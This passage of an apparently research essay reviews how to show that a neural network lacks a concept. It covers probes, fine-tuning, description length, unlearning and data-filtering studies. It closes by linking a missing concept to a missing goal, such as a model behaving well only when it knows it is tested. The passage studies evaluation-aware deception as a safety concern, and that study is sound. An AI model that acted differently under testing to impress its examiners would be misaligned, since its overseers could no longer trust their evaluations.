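| 0, 1 | 0 0 1 1 | 0 1 0 1 | 0 0 0 0 |
| 1, 0 | 1 1 0 0 | 1 0 1 0 | 0 0 0 0 |
| 1, 1 | 1 1 1 1 | 1 1 1 1 | 0 0 0 0 |
| Agreement | 100% | 50% | 100% |
| Separation | 50% | 25% | 0% |

The network that always answers 0 has perfect agreement, so the test needs both scores. Even the network that follows the meaning separates the states only half the time, because the random labels for leaving and staying are the same half the time. Vafa and colleagues therefore rescale both scores so that 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative.

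The scores depend only on which inputs share a state, so how the researcher describes the states does not matter. This avoids one problem with probing. A linear probe for the Othello board failed with the labels "black" and "white" and succeeded with "mine" and "yours", even though both descriptions sort positions into the same states.

### Planets without gravity

Vafa and colleagues' main example is a transformer with 109 million parameters that learned to predict the motion of planets. They simulated 10 million solar systems, recorded the planets' positions at regular intervals, and trained the network on the resulting 20 billion tokens. Its predictions had an R² above 0.9999. Its mean squared error one step ahead was about 6,000 times lower than that of a baseline that repeats the planet's last position.

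In Newtonian mechanics, these orbits depend on the bodies' masses, relative positions and relative velocities, which together make up the state. Because this state varies continuously, Vafa and colleagues adapted their test. They fine-tuned 100 copies of the network, each on 100 examples of a different simple function of the state, and compared them with an oracle, a small model that received the true state as its input. A network with the right inductive bias should have given similar answers for two inputs whenever the oracle did. The transformer often gave similar answers for very different states and different answers for similar ones.

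They then tested gravity directly. The force between a planet and its sun is

F = G*m*₁*m*₂ / *r*²

where *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the two masses, *r* is the distance between them and G is a constant. They fine-tuned the network to predict the size of this force in 9,000 simulated systems, adding two observations from each of 1,000 test systems. They took five samples of its predictions for the test systems and ran a program on each that searches for a formula to fit the numbers. It found a different formula every time, and none was close to Newton's. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19*m*₁)), and three of the five did not contain the distance at all. When the oracle made the predictions, the same search recovered Newton's law from all five samples.

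The oracle is a positive control for part of the procedure. It shows that the examples and the formula search are good enough for a learner that works from the true state. But the oracle looked up the two most similar states in the training data, so it can't show that fine-tuning would lead a transformer to use a state it already represented. Testing that would require a control transformer known to represent the state.

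Vafa and colleagues take the five formulas as a sign that the network behaves as if it applied a different law to each sample. A flexible formula search could also produce five different formulas from a single set of poor predictions, because each sample would contain different errors. Either way, the fine-tuned network did not predict force by Newton's law.

A smaller experiment in the same work shows why this does not prove that a concept is missing. Vafa and colleagues gave three language models from 2025 (o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) a planet's positions at 450 times and the force at ten of those times. They asked for the remaining values without mentioning that the values were forces. Most of the answers were poor. All three models could have stated Newton's law if asked, so a network can have a concept and still not apply it to a task that calls for it.

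### Force or ellipse

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced part of the failure to how the network received its data. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated each bin as a separate token. At the start of training, the embeddings of neighbouring bins are no more alike than those of distant bins, so the network has to learn from data which bins are close together. After training, a linear probe recovered a bin's position from its embedding with an R² of only about 0.86, and points on a circular orbit came out as four blurred clouds. A network that cannot locate planets precisely will have trouble computing the distance between them, and therefore the force.

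Liu and colleagues then trained transformers that received the coordinates as ordinary numbers, adding some noise during training to keep small errors from building up. These networks predicted orbits well, but whether they represented force precisely depended on how many past positions they could read. The table gives the highest R² that linear probes reached at any layer.

| | Reads 100 past positions | Reads 2 past positions |
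|---|---|---|
| Force on the planet | about 0.9 | 0.999 |
| Shape and orientation of the ellipse | 0.998 | about 0.9 |

A short calculation shows why two positions lead to force. If **r**(*t*) is the planet's position at time *t* and Δ is a short time step, then

**r**(*t* + Δ) ≈ 2**r**(*t*) − **r**(*t* − Δ) + Δ² × (force per unit of mass)

The first two terms continue the planet's motion in a straight line, and the force bends its path. A network that reads only two positions has little else to predict from. One that reads a hundred can work out which ellipse the planet is following and continue along it, as the astronomer Johannes Kepler did before Newton. The long-context networks also made more accurate predictions, which Liu and colleagues attribute to the ellipse being less sensitive to noise.

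### Why a rival representation strengthens the case

On its own, a probe score of 0.9 for force in the long-context network would have shown little. The probe might have been unsuited to the network's encoding, and the network's success at predicting orbits would have suggested that it had some notion of force. Liu and colleagues' comparison addresses both problems. The same kind of probe reads force almost perfectly from the similar two-position network, and the ellipse offers another explanation of how the long-context network predicts so well.

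An example with invented numbers shows how much this can matter. Suppose the network's accuracy leads someone to put the odds that it represents force at 4 to 1. They then run a probe that would miss force half the time if the network represented it, and would never find it otherwise. If the probe finds nothing, the odds fall to 2 to 1, so the network is still more likely than not to represent force. If a control network shows that the probe would miss force only one time in ten, the odds fall to 0.4 to 1 instead. And if the ellipse accounts for the network's accuracy, that accuracy is no longer a reason to expect force. If the odds therefore start out even, the failed probe lowers them to 0.1 to 1, or a probability of about 9 per cent.

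The orbit networks do not quite reach this standard. An R² of 0.9 is far from zero, although it leaves a hundred times as much variation unexplained as 0.999 does. In these simulations the force depends only on the planet's position, which is in the input, so the position may account for much of the 0.9. Probing an untrained network would show how much. The ellipse and the planet's position on it also determine the force, so a later layer could compute the force from them. The comparison supports only the conclusion that the long-context network does not encode force precisely in a linear form.

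The evidence that the network uses the ellipse also comes from linear probes, which cannot show that a network uses the information they detect. Researchers could test this by giving the planet a sudden push halfway through the sequence. A network that relies on the latest positions should recover within a few steps, while one that fits an ellipse to the whole history should predict badly until it has enough new positions. Similarly, a researcher who suspects that a checkpoint follows the word "not" instead of denial can test it on sentences like "She failed to leave", which express denial without the word "not".

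### When fine-tuning changes what it measures

The main reply to Vafa and colleagues is that fine-tuning may have damaged the representation they were looking for. In *The Observer Effect in World Models*, Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) repeated the orbit experiment with a transformer of the same size. They compared full fine-tuning, which Vafa and colleagues had used, with milder methods on 50 sets of orbits generated under conditions outside the training range.

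| Method | Correlation with the true force |
|---|---|
| Linear probe on the raw positions | 0.45 |
| Linear probe on the unchanged network | 0.91 |
| Fine-tuning the last layer only | 0.65 |
| Fine-tuning the whole network | 0.05 |

Internò and colleagues also examined how fine-tuning had changed the network. Activations in the deeper layers bore almost no resemblance to those before fine-tuning, and the most heavily altered neurons tracked the planet's speed and distance less closely than before, though they tracked mass just as well. The researchers attribute this to the fine-tuning data. Every example had a star of the same mass, whereas the original training data covered a wide range, so the network could reduce its error with shortcuts that failed elsewhere.

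This is a good explanation for one of the original failures, in which Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned the network on the eight planets of our solar system. It explains the five nonsensical formulas less well, since the 9,000 systems behind them had stars whose masses varied up to tenfold, according to Vafa and colleagues.

The correlation of 0.91 corresponds to an R² of at most 0.83, well short of the 0.999 in the two-position network, so this network represented force only roughly. Without an untrained network for comparison, it is also unclear how much of the 0.91 came from training. Still, the result makes it hard to say that the network had no usable information about force. It suggests that the network had a rough version, which fine-tuning then either left unused or destroyed.

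Fine-tuning can also suggest that a network already represented a concept when it didn't. Internò and colleagues tested networks that had been trained to predict simulated supernovae but did so poorly. Linear probes for the explosion's internal energy reached a correlation of only about 0.2 on the unchanged networks. After full fine-tuning, the correlation was 0.71, apparently because fine-tuning had taught the networks to predict the energy from scratch. Fine-tuning an untrained network in the same way would test this explanation.

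Fine-tuning doesn't always do this damage. In a simulation of turbulent gas, full fine-tuning did almost as well as the linear probe, with a correlation of 0.81 against 0.83. But researchers who report slow learning as evidence of absence should also probe the network before fine-tuning it. If the probe finds the concept but the fine-tuned network doesn't generalise by it, the concept may be present and the failure may be due to the fine-tuning. If neither finds it, the two results together are stronger evidence of absence than either alone, because fine-tuning can use nonlinear encodings that the probe would miss, and probing doesn't change the network.

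### The Othello result

The sharpest conflict between the two approaches concerns Othello. Probes can read nearly the whole board from a transformer trained on lists of moves, and altering the board in its activations alters its predictions. Vafa and colleagues trained a similar transformer and tested whether it generalised by the board:

| | Agreement on the same board | Separation of different boards |
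|---|---|---|
| Untrained transformer | 0.708 | 0.843 |
| Pretrained transformer | 0.703 | 0.624 |

Learning to predict moves had made the network no better at treating identical boards alike and worse at telling different boards apart.

Vafa and colleagues think the network does not use the board as a basis for learning new tasks. They suggest that it groups boards by which moves are legal next, since that is all its training required. The network treated different boards as more alike when they had the same legal moves, with a separation score of 0.458, compared with 0.625 for boards with different legal moves. When the researchers fine-tuned networks to draw the whole board, the drawings often contained mistakes but still allowed exactly the right moves.

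This rival representation explains less than the ellipse did. The overall separation score, 0.624, is almost the same as the score for boards with different legal moves, so pairs with the same legal moves must be very rare in the test. Grouping such boards together therefore can't explain the drop from 0.843.

Alternatively, the network may represent the board, but the test gives it little chance to benefit from doing so. Each board's label is random, so two boards that differ by one disc are as likely to have different labels as two that have nothing in common. The test boards were also unusually similar. Vafa and colleagues took them all from reorderings of the same ten opening moves, so that networks couldn't tell boards apart merely by which squares players had used. With the four starting discs, at most 14 squares are occupied, so any two of these boards match on at least 50 of the 64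 squares. A network that represents the board well, square by square, will tend to give such boards similar activations and therefore the same answer, which would lower its score for separation.

Results from the same work support this reading. Vafa and colleagues also trained the networks on three tasks whose answers depend on the board in a more natural way:

| Task | Untrained transformer | Pretrained transformer |
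|---|---|---|
| Are there more black or white discs? | 75.4% | 95.6% |
| Does Black have more discs in the top or the bottom half? | 85.5% | 96.5% |
| Does Black have more discs along the edges? | 96.7% | 99.6% |

The pretrained network did better on all three tasks, although the untrained one had matched or beaten it on both inductive bias scores. Vafa and colleagues point out that networks with better scores tended to do better on these tasks across all the designs they tested. Even if that is so, the transformer's scores are misleading about what pretraining achieved.

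The tie also appeared only in the transformer. In the four other designs tested, pretraining raised agreement on Othello, in one case from 0.303 to 0.682, while lowering separation. The scores also change with the amount of fine-tuning data, so a single pair describes a network only at a particular amount. With 10 examples per copy, the pretrained transformer scored 0.862 for agreement and 0.363 for separation; with 500, it scored 0.578 and 0.853. On balance, the Othello result is weak evidence that the network lacks the concept of the board. It shows that pretraining did not make arbitrary labels for individual boards easier to learn.

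To test for negation, a researcher should choose tasks that a network with the concept would learn easily, and check on a later checkpoint that they are easy to learn. Random labels for "she left" and "she stayed" are a fair test because there are only two states. Random labels for thousands of particular events, each affirmed or denied, would repeat the problem with Othello.

### Counting the examples

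A claim that a network would be slow to learn a concept needs a measure of speed. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* supplies one without changing the network, because the description length, the number of bits needed to send the labels to someone who has the activations, depends on how quickly a probe learns them. The sender transmits a small first block of labels without any compression. Sender and receiver then train the same probe on the labels sent so far, and the sender uses its predictions to compress the next block. With K possible labels, the total is

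bits = (size of first block) × log₂ K + the sum of −log₂ *p*(correct label) over all later labels

where each *p* comes from the probe trained on the blocks before it.

Suppose two probes reach the same final accuracy on a set of 1,000 yes-or-no labels, and each needs 1 bit per label before learning the concept and 0.1 bits per label afterward. The first learns the concept after 10 examples, so its total is 10 + 99 = 109 bits. The second learns it after 500, so its total is 500 + 50 = 550 bits.

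Description length often distinguishes cases where probes have similar accuracy. Probes for part of speech were right 97.8 per cent of the time on a layer of ELMo and 95.7 per cent on a version with random layers above its trained word vectors, but the description lengths were 192,000 and 294,000 bits. On the word vectors alone, a large probe was more accurate on arbitrary labels (96.3 per cent) than on real parts of speech (93.7 per cent), but the arbitrary labels took 302,000 bits to send and the real ones took 173,000.

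A total for a fixed set of labels still depends on the size of the set, so a comparison between two representations can reverse as the set grows. *Evaluating representations by the complexity of learning low-loss predictors* (Whitney, Song and colleagues, 2020) gives an example that extends the exclusive-or. Each input is a list of *d* zeros and ones, and the label records whether certain secret positions contain an odd number of ones. One representation is the correct label with occasional random errors, and the other is the list itself. With few examples, a probe does better on the noisy label, which it can copy. Once it has slightly more than *d* examples, a probe that can solve systems of equations will almost certainly work out the secret positions from the list and make no further mistakes. Someone with a small dataset would therefore wrongly choose the noisy label.

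Whitney and colleagues' solution is to decide first what counts as success. The researcher sets a tolerance ε for the average loss on new cases and measures one of two quantities:

- **sample complexity:** the smallest number of examples after which the loss is below ε
- **surplus description length:** the sum, over every number of examples, of the amount by which the loss exceeds ε

If no probe gets below ε with the available data, there is not yet enough data to say how many examples the concept takes. The result is still useful for a claim of absence because it gives a lower limit that others can check, such as "more than 5,000 examples with this kind of probe".

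Both quantities apply to fine-tuning as well, where the aim is often to find out whether a network already had an ability. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, distinguish eliciting an ability that a network already has from teaching it a new one. They measure how much of the information in the training labels ends up as knowledge that generalises:

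excess description length = Σ (loss on each example before training on it) − *n* × (final loss on new cases)

Suppose *n*, the number of examples, is 100, and the loss starts at 1 bit and ends at 0.1. The excess is 2 × 0.9 = 1.8 bits if the loss drops to 0.1 after two examples, and 45 bits if it drops after 50.

A small excess does not by itself show that the network had the concept. Random labels also give an excess of about zero, since the network pays 1 bit for each label and still loses 1 bit on every new case. The final loss distinguishes the two situations: when it is low, the network needed little information to succeed, and when it is high, the network learned nothing. Donoway and colleagues warn of other complications:

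- The excess depends on the training method, so comparisons between networks must keep the method fixed.
- A network may spend its first examples learning to answer in the required format. They advise scoring only the answer itself, such as "yes" or "no".
- A rule that applies in few cases contributes little to the excess, so a concept that matters only in rare situations again needs its own test.

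They also explain how a single example can have a large effect. A yes-or-no label takes at most 1 bit to send, but if 1,024 rules are possible and only one fits the example, the example removes 10 bits of uncertainty about the rule. A pretrained network may have a few candidate rules for a task, so one or two examples can be enough to select the right one.

Experiments support this. *Bits That Count* (2026) reports that eliciting an ability takes orders of magnitude less information than teaching one to a comparable level, and that a few bits from a single example can sometimes recover much of a model's best performance. Its controlled experiments link this pattern to whether the model already had relevant knowledge. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* (2025) instead limits how many weights training can change. Training 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters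 closed up to half of the gap between a pretrained model and a fully fine-tuned one, and training thousands to tens of thousands closed 95 per cent.

Training fewer weights might also partly answer Internò and colleagues' objection, because training that changes only 100 numbers has less room to overwrite a representation or build a new one. It would not remove the problem entirely, since even their milder method of fine-tuning only the last layer did worse than a probe.

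A researcher could choose a loss at which a network counts as having learned negation, then measure how many examples an early checkpoint and an untrained network each need to reach it. If both need about 10,000, the checkpoint's earlier training did not measurably help it learn negation. If the checkpoint needs only 50, it already had either the concept or most of what it takes to build it, even if probes failed to find the concept.

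## Checking the methods on networks made to lack a concept

Probes, interventions and fine-tuning can all give the wrong answer about a checkpoint, and researchers cannot tell how often from the checkpoint alone. Planted signals help only if the network stores the concept in the form the researcher planted. A better check is to run the whole procedure on networks where researchers already know whether the concept is represented.

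To make a network that lacks a concept, researchers can train one from scratch on data that leaves the concept out, or they can try to remove the concept from a trained network by changing its weights, which is called unlearning. (Erasure, by contrast, changes the activations and leaves the weights alone.) Ren, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, a survey of unlearning in language models, define success as matching the outputs of a network retrained without the data in question. They distinguish methods meant to remove knowledge from methods meant only to keep it out of the outputs, and they describe growing evidence that many methods meant to remove knowledge also only keep it out of the outputs. An unlearned network may therefore still contain the concept, which makes it a poor example of a network that lacks one. Unlearned networks are still useful for counting a test's errors, because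 a test is wrong if it finds nothing in a network that kept the knowledge.

### Recovering facts that seemed to be gone

*Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (Deeb and Roger, 2024) uses a strict definition, under which unlearning has removed a fact if the resulting weights would have been the same, apart from chance variation in training, had the fact been different. For example, if the World Health Organization had been founded in 1949 instead of 1948, a network that had lost this fact would have ended up with the same weights.

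Nobody can check this directly, so they used a substitute:

1. Choose facts that nobody could work out from one another, such as the years of unrelated events.
2. Unlearn all of them.
3. Fine-tune the network on four-fifths of the facts.
4. Test it on the remaining fifth.

The fine-tuning cannot teach the remaining facts, so if the network starts answering questions about them correctly again, it must have kept them. Deeb and Roger tried this mainly on Llama 3 8B with three unlearning methods. For facts learned in pre-training, the unlearned networks were at least 88 per cent as accurate after fine-tuning as the original network was after the same fine-tuning.

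They also ran the necessary control. They invented names and birth years, then fine-tuned a network that had never seen them on some of the pairs and tested it on the others. Its best accuracy was 31.2 per cent, compared with 25 per cent for guessing among four options, so the procedure scores only slightly above chance when the network has no knowledge to recover.

The 88 per cent is a ratio of raw accuracies, which slightly overstates the recovery. If the original network scores 80 per cent, a network that only guesses, and so scores 25 per cent, already has a recovery rate of 25/80, or 31 per cent. In another test, Deeb and Roger first taught a network the invented birthdays by fine-tuning and then tried to make it unlearn them. Two of the three methods left a recovery rate below 35 per cent, which is close to guessing, so they may really have removed the birthdays. Deeb and Roger suspect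 that facts added by fine-tuning are easier to remove than facts from pre-training, so tests on such facts could make unlearning look better than it is.

In another experiment, they deliberately hid knowledge in a network. They taught it the birthdays by training only the first half of the layers, then unlearned them by training only the second half, so the first half kept what it had learned. Accuracy on the unlearned birthdays was 35 per cent after unlearning and rose to 83 per cent after fine-tuning on other birthdays. The procedure therefore finds knowledge hidden in this way. They warn that it could miss facts hidden separately in different parts of a network, because uncovering some would not uncover the rest.

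### Restoring a forgotten class of images

In *Suppression or Deletion*, Jang, Lee and colleagues (2026) looked for information left in a network's activations after unlearning. They started with an image classifier pretrained on ImageNet-21K, a large collection of labelled photographs, and fine-tuned it to sort images into ten classes. They applied twelve unlearning methods to make it forget one class, birds in one dataset and gas pumps in another.

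To test for the class, they used sparse autoencoders to pick out the 20 or 40 features at a layer that best identified it. They ran the same image through the original and the unlearned classifier, and changed each chosen feature in the unlearned one:

new value = unlearned value + 10 × (original value − unlearned value)

The remaining layers then finished the computation. If the classifier predicted the forgotten class again, Jang and colleagues concluded that unlearning had suppressed the information without deleting it.

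Every unlearned classifier recognised less than 1 per cent of the gas pumps. After restoration at the best of three layers, the same eight of the twelve recognised more than 80 per cent of both the gas pumps and the birds. The table shows accuracy on the forgotten class for six of the methods.

| Method | Birds: before, after | Gas pumps: before, after |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining without the class | 0%, 99.6% | 0%, 99.0% |
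| Random labels for the class | 0%, 100% | 0%, 99.8% |
| SCRUB | 6.0%, 100% | 0%, 95.9% |
| SSD (weakens selected weights) | 1.3%, 48.3% | 0%, 38.6% |
| Bad Teacher | 9.5%, 0.6% | 0.2%, 7.4% |
| EU-K (resets layers) | 0%, 0% | 0%, 0% |

The first row is surprising because retraining without the bird images is supposed to be the ideal way to make a network that lacks the concept. But the retraining started from a checkpoint pretrained on ImageNet-21K, which contains many birds, so the network had already learned what birds look like. Jang and colleagues conclude that features from pretraining survive retraining. Anyone who had used this network as a known case of absence would have mislabelled it, and would then have counted a good test as wrong for detecting birds.

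Restoration has a weakness as a test of presence. The restored values come from the original classifier, which recognises birds, and the formula amplifies the difference between the two networks tenfold, so a feature at 0 in the unlearned network and 1 in the original becomes 10. Success shows that the later layers can still turn these features into the answer "bird", but not that the unlearned network computes the features from the image by itself. None of the twelve methods trains a network from scratch without birds, so it is also unclear how much accuracy the procedure would produce in a network that never learned the concept.

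The zeros are also open to doubt. EU-K resets layers, so the later layers may no longer respond to the original network's features, even if earlier layers still distinguish birds from everything else. A new probe on those earlier layers would help show whether they do.

### What a network that never had the class can recover

Dehghani, Piantanida and Shateri (2026), in *Source-Free Class Relearning*, include the missing comparison. Their test uses no images during relearning. They freeze everything except a classifier's last layer and generate random lists of numbers to stand in for its activations. They relabel the ones about which the classifier is least certain as the forgotten class, and keep the ones about which it is most certain under their existing labels. They retrain the last layer on this artificial data, then measure accuracy on real images. These are the averages over the ten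 classes of CIFAR-10, each forgotten in turn, with a classifier called ResNet-18:

| Network | Accuracy on the class before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Never trained on the class | 0% | 32.7% |
| Negative Gradient+ | 0.01% | 23.1% |
| SCRUB | 0% | 33.2% |
| DELETE | 0% | 95.2% |
| Bad Teacher | 1.1% | 96.2% |

A network that has never seen a class can apparently learn from random numbers to recognise a third of that class's images. This is probably because unfamiliar images tend to fall where the classifier is uncertain, and the procedure gives that whole region the missing label. Without a comparison to such a network, the 33 per cent for SCRUB would look like leftover knowledge. Dehghani and colleagues therefore count only how far a score exceeds that of a network retrained without the same class.

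The relearning results also conflict with those of the restoration study. Restoration recovered nearly everything after SCRUB and almost nothing after Bad Teacher, whereas relearning did the reverse. The two studies used different classifiers, so the unlearning methods may have worked differently on each. But a researcher who ran only one of these tests could have concluded that a class had been deleted when the other test would have recovered it.

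### How fast knowledge returns

The same comparison makes relearning speed meaningful. Deeb and Roger object that if forgotten knowledge returns after, say, 200 training steps, nobody can tell whether 200 is few or many. A network that never had the knowledge provides the answer. Dorna, Mekala and colleagues (2025), in *OpenUnlearning*, a collection of unlearning methods and tests, train both networks on the forgotten data and compare how much each improves:

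*r* = (improvement of the network that never had it) / (improvement of the unlearned network)

If the first improves by 0.1 and the second by 0.4, *r* is 0.25, and the unlearned network evidently had a head start.

In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) trained networks with 254 million parameters on English Wikipedia and tried to keep biology out, then fine-tuned each one on biology until it predicted biology text as well as an ordinary network. This took 13 million tokens after RMU, a well-known unlearning method that scrambles activations on the unwanted topic. A network trained without the biology articles needed 85 million, and one trained without medicine, chemistry and environment articles as well needed 92 million. RMU had hidden biology well enough to raise the prediction error, but the network relearned it with about a seventh of the data that the more strictly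 filtered network needed.

These figures depend on how well the researcher fine-tunes, and poor fine-tuning will lead them to overestimate how much knowledge a network lacks. *DETER* (2026), a study of suppressing capabilities during pre-training, cites evidence that earlier methods can resist fine-tuning for much less time than reported when the fine-tuning settings are stronger, so it tunes the learning rate.

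A model can recover unlearned knowledge when it is trained on data about other subjects. In *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026) made a Llama 2 model unlearn ten fictitious authors, then tried to restore the authors' names by training it on one of two sets of questions. The first set asked about the same authors but not for their names, for example about their birthplaces. The second asked for the names of different authors, using the same wording as questions about the unlearned names. In one comparison, training on the first set restored no names even after many steps, while training on the second restored names after a few.

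This is strong evidence of hidden knowledge, since nobody can infer one invented author's name from another's. It also suggests that unlearning had mostly taught the model not to answer questions of a certain form.

Yoon and colleagues found that even "Lorem ipsum" filler text restored answers about Harry Potter roughly as well as text about Harry Potter did. This result is harder to interpret because they measured how much the answers' wording overlapped with the original model's. Dorna and colleagues point out that an answer can score well on this measure by matching words unrelated to the fact in question.

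### Ignorance from the start

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained language models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens, aiming for models that lacked specialised biological knowledge that could be used for harm. Their stricter filter dropped every document containing at least two terms from a list, which removed about 8 per cent of the documents in the main stage of training. A milder version used a trained classifier to let harmless documents back in during the final stage.

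When O'Brien and colleagues rated each possible answer separately, the filtered models scored near chance, and their general abilities did not suffer. The researchers then fine-tuned the models on text about the missing subject. The models resisted relearning it for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens, over ten times as long as models protected by earlier methods applied after training. Fine-tuning on unrelated Wikipedia text left the filtered models' scores unchanged, but quickly undid circuit breaking, a method that scrambles a finished model's activations on the unwanted topic. Fine-tuning on unrelated text therefore distinguished the two kinds of network without any risk of teaching them the subject.

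A careless test could have appeared to find knowledge in models that lacked it. Always picking the longest answer would have scored 46 per cent on the original multiple-choice questions. O'Brien and colleagues removed questions that three other models could answer from the options alone.

They also asked 1,000 questions with and without a passage containing the answer. The filtered models did well when given the passage, so they had the concepts needed to understand it and draw the right conclusion, even though they lacked the facts. This makes such networks a poor test case for missing concepts, though they are a good one for missing facts.

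Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed medicine from the training of models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. They compared dropping whole medical documents with dropping only the medical words and phrases. The largest models trained with the second method scored around chance on two medical exams and predicted medical text no better than an ordinary model trained with 1/7,000 of the computing power. For models trained without whole medical documents, the fraction was about 1/30. The effect of filtering grew with model size.

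Filtering greatly reduced the models' medical knowledge but did not eliminate it. Even the ordinary model with one 7,000th of the training has learned something about medical text, if only its grammar and most common words. The filtered models could still produce medical words when a question contained them.

### Removing words without removing the concept

A network can learn a concept from text that the filter leaves in, most simply from stray fragments. Rathi and Radford recall that GPT-2, which OpenAI trained on English web pages, had some basic ability in French because English pages occasionally quote it. Shilov and colleagues produced the same effect on purpose with children's stories in English and Spanish. When even a little of the Spanish got past the filter, the model became much better at Spanish.

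A network can also learn from words it reads but never has to predict. Rathi and Radford used two versions of word-level filtering, one that replaces medical terms with a placeholder and one that leaves the terms in the text and only stops the model from learning to produce them. They warn that in the second version the model might still develop representations of the terms, because the terms help it predict the words that follow.

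The hardest case is a concept the network can infer from other things it learns. Suppose a researcher deletes every sentence containing "not", "no" or "never". The remaining text still includes "She failed to leave", "She left without her coat" and "He denied it", and a network that predicts such text well will need to distinguish events that happened from events that didn't. A filter could also remove every document about training language models but leave thousands about exams, employee evaluations, statistics and software testing. A capable network might form a fair idea of its own situation from those.

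Deeb and Roger avoid this problem by using only facts that are practically impossible to guess, but few concepts meet that condition. A network trained without documents that mention a concept may still represent it, so a researcher who assumes the concept is absent may wrongly conclude that a test gave a false positive.

One way to make a network that lacks a concept is to write its training data. A researcher could generate stories from two versions of a small artificial grammar, only one of which includes a way to say that an event did not happen. In stories from the other version, every event happens as stated, so nothing would lead a network trained on them to learn about denial. Such networks would be small and unlike real language models, but there would be little doubt about which ones lacked the concept.

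### Counting a test's mistakes

Dorna and colleagues trained 30 copies of a small Llama model on data that included facts about certain fictitious authors, and 30 on similar data without those facts. They then checked how well twelve measures separated the two groups. Comparing the wording of answers gave an AUROC of 0.79, while comparing the probabilities of right and wrong answers gave 0.95. *Open-MMUnlearning* (2026) extends this kind of check to models that handle images as well as text.

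Lee, Kim and Jo (2026), in *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching*, repeated the exercise with 20 measures, whose AUROCs ranged from 0.65 to 0.97. The best was their own. They take a network that knows a fact and replace its activations at one layer with those of an unlearned network reading the same text. They then see how far the log-probability of the right answer falls, and compare that with the fall caused by activations from a network that never learned the fact:

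share erased = fall with the unlearned network / fall with the network that never learned it

They limit the share to between 0 and 1 and average it over layers, giving more weight to layers where the second fall is larger.

In one example, about an author who wrote historical fiction, the falls at layer 13 were 0.30 and 1.30, so unlearning had erased only 23 per cent. A simpler measure, which decodes each layer's activations directly with the network's own output stage, gave 100 per cent. Over all layers, the two methods gave 21 and 80 per cent. Lee and colleagues explain that unlearning had shifted the activations into a form that the fixed decoder could not read, though the later layers of the original network still could. A probe for negation fitted on a finished network could likewise miss negation in early checkpoints if it is applied to them unchanged.

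An AUROC does not say how often a test is wrong, because that depends on where the researcher draws the line between "absent" and "present". With the line fixed, the researcher can simply count. These counts are invented:

| Networks | Number | Test finds nothing | Test finds the concept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained without the concept | 40 | 36 | 4 |
| Trained with it | 40 | 2 | 38 |
| Trained with it, then unlearned, but later recovered it | 40 | 22 | 18 |

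The test wrongly reports the concept as present in 4 of the 40 cases where it is missing, or 10 per cent. It wrongly reports the concept as absent in 5 per cent of ordinary networks that have it and 55 per cent of networks that hide it. If a new network either lacks the concept or is an ordinary network that has it, a report of absence is 0.90/0.05 = 18 times as likely when the concept is missing as when it is present. If the alternative is a network that hides the concept, the ratio is only 0.90/0.55, or about 1.6, so the report is almost worthless as evidence that the concept is missing.

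Dorna and colleagues set the threshold where overall accuracy is highest. In an argument like Byrnes's, overlooking a concept is the dangerous mistake, so a researcher should choose a threshold that rarely misses the concept, even if it produces more false alarms.

A test's error rates are also uncertain when it is tried on only a few networks. If it makes no mistakes on 30 networks that have the concept, it could still wrongly report the concept absent in up to 9.5 per cent of such networks, at 95 per cent confidence. Lowering that limit to 1 per cent takes about 300 networks, which is feasible for small models but too expensive for large ones. The networks should also be independent, which rules out using differently fine-tuned copies of one pretrained model.

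### Using the rates for another concept

An error rate measured on facts about fictitious authors may be a poor guide to the error rate for negation, let alone for a model's understanding that it is in training. Even small changes in the test affect the result. Dorna and colleagues and Lee and colleagues both tested the measure based on wording on the same benchmark, with similar models and the same number of networks, but found AUROCs of 0.79 and 0.72 respectively. In one network, Lee and colleagues found that unlearning had erased 62 per cent of the information behind answers to yes-or-no questions, but less than 5 per cent for every other type of answer, such as names and book titles.

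Filtering kept specialised facts out of O'Brien and colleagues' models, but others have had mixed results when filtering out toxic text to make models less toxic. O'Brien and colleagues suspect this is because precise knowledge comes from a small number of documents, while general tendencies don't depend on any particular ones. Negation is even more widespread than toxicity, so no filter on ordinary text could produce a fluent network that lacks the concept.

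The networks in these studies either learned the facts thoroughly or never saw them, so they are easier cases than an early checkpoint. Networks with partial exposure can fill this gap. Lee and colleagues tested networks that had seen half of the facts in question and estimated the missing share at 46 to 50 per cent, depending on the size of the model. This is reasonably close to the true share, but each network had learned half the facts well, so the test does not cover networks that have only partly learned a concept.

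A researcher studying negation in early checkpoints could therefore choose several concepts that are about as common and abstract as negation but can be left out of artificial data, and train networks on data containing none, a little or a lot of each. The whole search has to be run on every network with the same probes, layers and cut-offs, because the error rate depends on the whole search. If the rates differ widely between concepts, the highest rate of false absence is the safest to assume for negation.

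## From a missing concept to a missing goal

Suppose probes, interventions and fine-tuning all indicate that an early checkpoint lacks the concept of being tested. Byrnes's argument implies that the checkpoint then has no goal about being tested, so it can't be behaving well only to impress its examiners. The step from a missing concept to a missing goal needs its own argument, and it can fail even when the measurements are sound.

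### Why a goal needs the distinction

The best argument for inferring a missing goal from a missing concept is that if a network's later layers receive nothing that differs between tests and ordinary conversations, they cannot produce different behaviour in the two. This holds whatever goals the network has, so the argument does not rely on any theory of goals.

A short calculation extends this to small differences. Take a set of conversations, half of them tests, and let *q* be the highest accuracy with which any predictor in some class can pick out the tests from the activations. If the class includes the rest of the network's own computation, then for any behaviour

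| *p*(behaviour in tests) − *p*(behaviour elsewhere) | ≤ 2*q* − 1

This holds because the behaviour itself can serve as a probe. Suppose a model refuses 40 per cent of requests in tests and 30 per cent elsewhere. Guessing "test" whenever it refuses is right for 40 per cent of the tests and 70 per cent of the other conversations, or 55 per cent overall. So if no predictor in the class can beat 55 per cent, the rate of any behaviour can differ by at most 10 points between tests and other conversations.

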